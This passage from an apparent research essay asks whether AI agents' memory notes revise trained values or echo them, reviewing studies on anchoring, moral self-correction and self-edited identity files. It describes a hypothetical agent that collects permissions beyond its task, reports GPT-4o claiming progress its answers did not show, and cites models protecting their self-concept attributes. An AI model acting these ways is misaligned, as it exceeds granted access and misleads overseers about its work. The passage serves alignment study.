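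These figures apply to stores with a single question and a short answer, and they depend on how the program chooses records. When it ranked records by similarity to the question instead of choosing at random, it returned the same eight at every step. Ranking strengthened whichever side started with the majority. It cut the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53 to 3 per cent in stores that began with one false record in ten, but every run ended mostly false in stores that began with nine false records in ten. Only two models completed enough of this test to count, with ten runs each at each starting level. A common keyword method would favour early notes even more directly, because all records on the topic tied and the program returned the oldest.

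True records helped most when they were added early. In runs of 150 steps, the store ended mostly false 47 per cent of the time with no true records added. With fifteen added, the figure was 40 per cent if they came last, 33 per cent if they were spread evenly and 20 per cent if they came first. Early records have more effect because the store is still small. Adding one true record to a store of ten lowers the false share to 10/11 of its previous value, compared with 150/151 in a store of 150. Each percentage comes from only fifteen runs, but the schedules ranked in the same order with 220 runs each.

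A filter that accepted only answers agreeing with the majority of records made the problem worse. It rejected corrections, so stores that had begun mostly false became 99 per cent false with every model. Inflated self-grades could have a similar effect if an agent used them to decide which notes to keep.

### Early notes as anchors

An early note can influence later ones even when they outnumber it. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated a child's visits to several doctors. Language models played the doctors and wrote to a shared medical record. The child had developed sudden psychiatric symptoms after an infection, and specialists disagree about whether infections can cause such symptoms. After each visit, the researchers asked the model whether it believed the infection had caused the child's symptoms.

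Early entries strongly influenced later reasoning even when new evidence contradicted them, and hiding those entries reduced the effect. The order of visits also affected the doctors' opinions. A model playing a paediatrician became more inclined to blame the infection if a rheumatologist, the specialist most open to that explanation, had written in the record early on. The order also changed the available evidence, because it determined which laboratory tests the doctors had requested by then.

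When the researchers added a bulletin saying that a medical association had made the syndrome a research priority, every doctor's position shifted except the neurologist's, which barely moved. The roles came from instructions such as "you are a pediatric neurologist", so the doctors' positions were not simply the model's defaults, but the details of each role came from training. Within one simulation, an early note determined what some readers believed, while others kept to a prior. The study covers a single invented case with three runs for each order of visits, which is too little to show how often either happens.

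### When the weights win, and when early notes win

A return to the prior is most likely when each session gets only a brief, ambiguous trace of the last one and no new results, and the model's prior on the subject is strong. The lifespan chains met all these conditions. Agents seldom do, because a lesson written in plain words is much harder to misread than a random age. If a note in the worked example pointed to its writer's hypothesis with probability 0.99 instead of 0.7, the session after a first note for B would write A only 4 per cent of the time. The chain would move away from B slowly, but the probability of A would still reach 0.8 eventually.

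Early notes have the advantage when the program keeps them and retrieves them repeatedly, and the question is about something the model knows little about. Much of what agents store is unfamiliar to the model, such as where a file is or how one company's system behaves. In these cases, the first conclusion tends to survive whether it came from the model's weights, a chance event or a user's passing remark.

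Premise 5 is therefore half right. Rewriting a note from the previous note does little to correct it, and in GPT-6.1 Sol's chains most mistakes survived into the next version. But what survives comes from the first notes, and need not be the prior. The experiments by Liu and by Zhang and colleagues also show that much of the loss is avoidable, since the same models wrote much better notes from the full record. Neither experiment tested whether those notes were also free of the writer's prior.

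## Whether lessons about values behave like lessons about facts

Premise 6 is that lessons about values behave like lessons about facts. It was meant to extend premise 4 from tools and bugs to the weight-level values in the argument's conclusion. But evidence does change many lessons about tools, so premise 6 now implies that evidence should be able to revise lessons about values too, which weakens the argument. If values resist evidence more than beliefs do, premise 6 is false, and the claim that notes echo values needs separate support.

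Lessons about values may behave differently from lessons about facts, because a failed test can show that a belief is false but not that a goal is wrong. Suppose an agent prefers finishing quickly to checking its work, and it finishes an episode quickly but makes a mistake. The agent can see the mistake, but it has to use the values it already has to decide how much the mistake matters.

Decision theory keeps these two parts of a choice separate. An agent that chooses by expected value scores an action a as

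V(a) = Σₒ p(o | a, E) u(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, E is the evidence so far, and u(o) is how much the agent values each outcome. A new episode adds to E and so changes the probabilities, but E does not appear in u. Language models may not calculate anything like this. The formula still shows how an agent can learn from an episode without changing what it wants.

### What can count against a value

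People revise their values, and an agent can have some of the same reasons to revise its own. A user can tell it that it weighed speed against care wrongly. A written principle, such as a rule to hold only the access a task requires, gives it an external standard. Its own judgements can also conflict, for instance if it approves of broad access in its own log but criticises the same access in another agent's.

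Philosophers call the removal of such conflicts reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to John Rawls in 1971 and describes it as revising principles and judgements about cases until they agree. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a wider version that also includes background theories, whose support should be largely independent of the moral judgements. Facts can then affect values indirectly. For example, an agent that cares about security and learns that attackers exploit unused permissions has a reason to stop wanting permissions it doesn't use.

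The agent that judged itself leniently could become coherent by being stricter with itself or more lenient with others. Coherence doesn't settle which is right, and the agent's weights may determine the outcome. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency and validity separately. A model is consistent if its verdict stays the same when the options appear in reverse order. One test of validity is whether it avoids automatically siding with the narrator of an advice post. The paper reports that training models on moral arguments they had themselves rewarded made them decisive but easily swayed.

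When a user corrects an agent, the agent may record the lesson merely out of deference to that user. An experimenter could check for this by reversing the correction. If the agent records "hold more permissions" as readily as "hold fewer", it has learned what this user wants, and it may return to its own preference with the next user.

### An agent that collects permissions

Suppose training rewarded an agent for finishing tasks that often required extra permissions, and the trained model now seeks permissions for their own sake. In one episode, it has to correct a date in a report. It asks for access to the report, the customer database and the payroll system, and receives all three before it starts. It corrects the date and never opens the database or the payroll system.

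The agent will ask for an extra permission if

qB + k > c

where q is the chance that the permission helps, B is the benefit if it does, c is the cost of asking, and k is the value the agent places on simply holding it. Let B be 10 and c be 2, and suppose the episode lowers q from 0.5 to 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.) For an agent that wants permissions only as a means, k is 0, so the left side falls from 5 to 1 and it stops asking. If k is 3, the left side falls from 8 to 4 and it continues. Both agents learned the same fact, but only one changed its behaviour.

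The agent might now write "ask for fewer permissions". This note could be a revision of the trained preference, because it opposes that preference and the episode supports it. But security writing often advises keeping access to a minimum, and a model may recommend this by default while doing the opposite. In that case, the note repeats what the model already tends to say.

The lesson "Ask for permissions earlier" is an echo. The agent blamed the timing even though the permissions arrived before the work began, and it could have written the same lesson after an episode in which they were useful. If the permissions had arrived too late, the lesson might have been sensible.

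The agent might also write nothing, as a Reflexion agent would after correcting the date successfully. Writing nothing is neither an echo nor a revision, and it leaves the preference unchanged. Omissions do more harm when they are selective. If extra permissions help in two episodes out of ten and the agent writes only about those two, a later session will find two notes in favour of asking for them and none against.

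The three tests would separate these cases as follows.

| Result | Change the evidence | Change the writer | Ask for advice without an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask for fewer", as a revision | The advice appears mainly when permissions were useless | A model without the preference gives it too | The agent seldom gives it |
| "Ask earlier", as an echo | The advice appears whether permissions were useful or useless | A model without the preference seldom gives it | The agent already advises asking early |
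| No note, as selective silence | The agent writes only when permissions helped | A model without the preference records the waste | No comparison is possible |

A note that passes as a revision may still concern only the means. "Extra permissions did not help" lowers q but does not change k. An experimenter could test whether the preference has changed by giving the agent a new task in which asking has no downside and the instructions guarantee that extra permissions cannot help. An agent that wants permissions only as a means has no reason to ask. If the agent reads its note and still asks, the lesson has not overcome the preference.

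### Moral self-correction

Early research on whether models can improve their own moral judgements used single answers rather than stored notes. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested three small models on two benchmarks. BBQ consists of questions about members of social groups. The researchers used only the questions with too little information to answer, so the right answer was always "unknown" and choosing a person revealed a stereotype. RealToxicity measures how offensive a model's continuation of a text is.

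In one condition, the models received a general instruction, such as not to rely on stereotypes. In another, a separate model commented on each answer without answering the question itself. The exchange lasted five rounds. The table gives some of the final results for Mistral-7B when it did not write out its reasoning.

| Task | No correction | Instruction | Outside feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
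| Age (per cent correct) | 58.6 | 87.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Disability (per cent correct) | 69.4 | 88.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Religion (per cent correct) | 89.6 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 94.3 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

The researchers then asked whether the models recognised what they were correcting. They had Mistral-7B name the stereotyped group in each BBQ passage, and for four of the six biases, it did worse with the self-correction exchange in its prompt than without. They also showed it two of its own continuations from the same exchange and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than it had made its text less toxic. When it had both its own written reasoning and outside feedback, its answers followed the reasoning more closely than the feedback. The researchers conclude that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback effectively.

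The second half of that conclusion fits poorly with the study's results, because feedback beat the bare instruction on all 12 tasks. Feedback saying, in some form, that the answer was unknown brought accuracy to at least 99.7 per cent on the four biases tested. Because the right answer never varied, a model could have scored well by learning to say "unknown" without changing how it judged people. The models were also small and are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

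Later studies looked at what such instructions do inside a model. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that repeating the instruction activates moral concepts and reduces the model's uncertainty, so its performance settles over successive rounds. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested six models on four tasks. The prompts shifted the models' internal activations in much the same directions as steering vectors, which researchers build by contrasting two kinds of text and add to the activations to change behaviour. Adding the prompt's shift directly could change behaviour more than the prompt did. Both results suggest the instruction draws on concepts the model acquired in training, but neither study gave a model evidence against one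 of its values.

### Models that rewrite their own principles

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and either saved it or declared itself finished. The models had no assigned goal in some runs, had to make themselves happier in others, and had to make themselves better in the rest. Stroganov ran each model three times under each condition, for 54 runs in all.

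Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version on. The wording was less stable. In 22 runs, the model at some point dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. To compare final prompts, Stroganov divided the number of value terms two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models.

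He also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting, much like a baseline taken without an episode. For all five, the final prompts were closer to the model's own baseline than to any other model's. So when models revised their stated values without outside evidence, they stayed near their defaults. This is consistent with reflection mostly repeating what is already in the weights, but the models had also encountered no reason to change.

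A model's stated values can also diverge from its behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o produced 101 versions and claimed steady progress in its notes. When a judge blindly compared answers from before and after 20 successive changes in GPT-4o's self-improvement runs, it did not reliably prefer either version's answers. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reasoning, where models left to evaluate themselves increasingly rephrased their earlier conclusions. They recovered temporarily after one step of outside checking.

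Giving a model a written standard can change which values it applies when it reflects. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model critiques its responses against a supplied list of principles. To compare it with an existing self-critique method, the researchers had to rewrite that method's prompts to mention the list. They report that without this change, the model fell back on principles it had probably learned in training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and followed the supplied ones less well. A model asked only to reflect therefore tends to apply its trained standard. Even a model that follows a supplied list may not adopt it, and may return to its own standard once the list is gone.

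Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, put short value statements in the instructions of a coding agent built on Claude Opus 5. One statement favoured openness to change, and another favoured conservation, meaning caution and continuity. The agent improved a program over 15 sessions, and the researchers restored the statement before each one. They did this ten times per statement on each of six tasks. On a task about drawing a polygon, every run with the openness statement beat every run with the conservation statement.

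When the researchers let the agents revise their statements, the differences in performance shrank because the best-performing values did worse and the worst-performing did better. A drift towards the model's own defaults would produce this pattern and would explain why agents gave up an advantage. But similar scores do not prove that the statements became similar, since different values can lead to equally good programs.

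### Agents that edit their identity files

Some agents keep a file that describes their character and can edit it as they work. Such a file is closer to a note about values, because the agent makes the edits in response to events.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 characters played by Claude Haiku 4.5 in a desert where water was scarce. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless, and each had a fixed original profile and an editable copy. After enough important events, a character compared the two profiles and decided whether to revise the copy. Across nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, including 27 promises not to deceive themselves. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

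If the model's training pulled it back towards its usual values, ruthless characters should add rules that protect others more often than helpful characters drop or weaken theirs. The evidence for this is very thin. In one run, the seven ruthless characters gained nine boundaries, but only one protected other people. In a second study, with three shorter runs, ruthless characters gained two such protective boundaries in each of two runs and none in the third. Only eight of the 75 characters in those three runs changed their profiles. Ng and colleagues never ran the model without assigned characters, so they can't separate the effect of training from the effects of the setting or of a prompt that invites a story about personal change.

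Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, asked whether restoring an identity file also restores behaviour. The file first told a GPT-4.1-mini agent to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a brisk, decisive agent, and simulated users rewarded speed and confidence while the agent decided what to store in memory. He then put back the original file and kept the memory. A judging model scored how strongly the answers showed the brisk style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited file and memory, and 5.4 after the file was back to normal. The share of the change that remained was

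(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This is the opposite of a return to defaults, but the test had only five tasks, and the stored memories were about what users wanted. Tallam also ran no control in which the agent collected the same memories under the original file. The users' requests alone might have produced all of the remaining effect, much as requests for speed became standing goals in the notes that coding agents wrote.

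*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) avoided the problem by not letting its agents edit their own personality files, because of drift reported elsewhere.

### Whether a model's account of its values carries them

A note preserves a value only if its words lead a reader to act on it. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) measured this with ten models and 110 choices between two options, such as a nation that helps its own poorest citizens first and one that sends aid wherever the need is greatest. Each model wrote a description of itself. The researchers gave the description to other models and to fresh sessions of the same model, then scored how closely their choices matched the original model's, with 1 meaning identical.

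Two sessions of the same model scored 0.979 without a description, and unrelated models scored about 0.89. On average, reading another model's description brought a reader no closer to its author. A plain list of the author's answers did raise readers' scores, to at least 0.955, so readers could in principle follow such texts. Reading its own description moved even the author away from its usual choices, lowering its score from 0.979 to 0.918. Unrelated prose of about the same length moved it almost as far.

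Preferences that came from explicit instructions behaved differently. The researchers gave some models a written policy stating what to prefer and asked them to describe themselves while following it. Those descriptions raised other models' scores by 0.185, nearly as much as the 0.198 gain from the policy itself. The models that wrote the descriptions could read the policy, so this does not show that they could describe values acquired in training.

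For memory, this means that a note can sound exactly like its writer without passing on the writer's values. The resemblance is weak evidence that the next session will act on those values.

### A crossed experiment

Premise 6 is untested, because none of these experiments measured whether evidence changes the values in notes that agents write about their own episodes. Stroganov's models had no episodes to learn from, the experiment with the desert characters had no comparison without a role, and the descriptions in the Quine test recorded preferences that no one tried to revise.

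A direct test would start with two copies of one model, trained to differ in a single value. P would be trained to value extra permissions for their own sake, and Q to value holding as few as possible. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, show that changes this narrow are feasible. They trained five open models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goals. Each version became more likely to protect the attribute it had learned to identify with, and its attitude to the other attributes hardly changed.

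For comparison, the experimenter would train another pair of copies to hold opposite beliefs about which of two tools is more reliable. Without memory, every copy should choose its favoured option at the same rate, say 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise, a difference between values and beliefs might only reflect how thoroughly each was trained.

All the writers would read identical logs, written by a script and attributed to an unnamed agent, because labelling a log as the model's own can change its judgement. Extra permissions would help in some logs and go unused in others. Further versions would add a user's correction, a written principle, or two of the writer's own conflicting verdicts. Some corrections should favour extra permissions and others should oppose them, to detect whether a writer simply defers to the user. Each writer would also give advice several times without seeing a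 log, as a baseline. To keep the evidence about permissions and tools comparable in strength, the experimenter could select logs that shift the original, untrained model's advice by the same amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the writers produced these shares of lessons.

| Lesson | Writer | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the first tool" | Trained to trust it | 0.9 | 0.2 |
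| "Use the first tool" | Trained to distrust it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "Ask for extra permissions" | P | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "Ask for extra permissions" | Q | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Reversing the evidence changes the lessons about tools by 0.7 and those about permissions by only 0.2. Changing the writer changes the tool lessons by 0.1 and the permission lessons by 0.6. On these figures, premise 6 would be false, and lessons about values would mostly be echoes of the writer's priors even though lessons about facts were not. If corrections or principles moved the permission lessons about as far as test results moved the tool lessons, the premise would hold for agents given corrections or principles.

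Fresh sessions of P, Q and the original model would each read every permission lesson and then do the task in which extra permissions are free and certain to be useless. If P writes "ask for fewer" and the original model does so but P still asks for extra permissions, P's weights have overridden the revision it wrote. If the original model starts collecting permissions after reading P's notes, the notes have given it a value it did not have.

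A preference from brief extra training may be easier to revise than one formed over a model's whole training. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with released models that already differ on some value, although those models will differ in many other ways.
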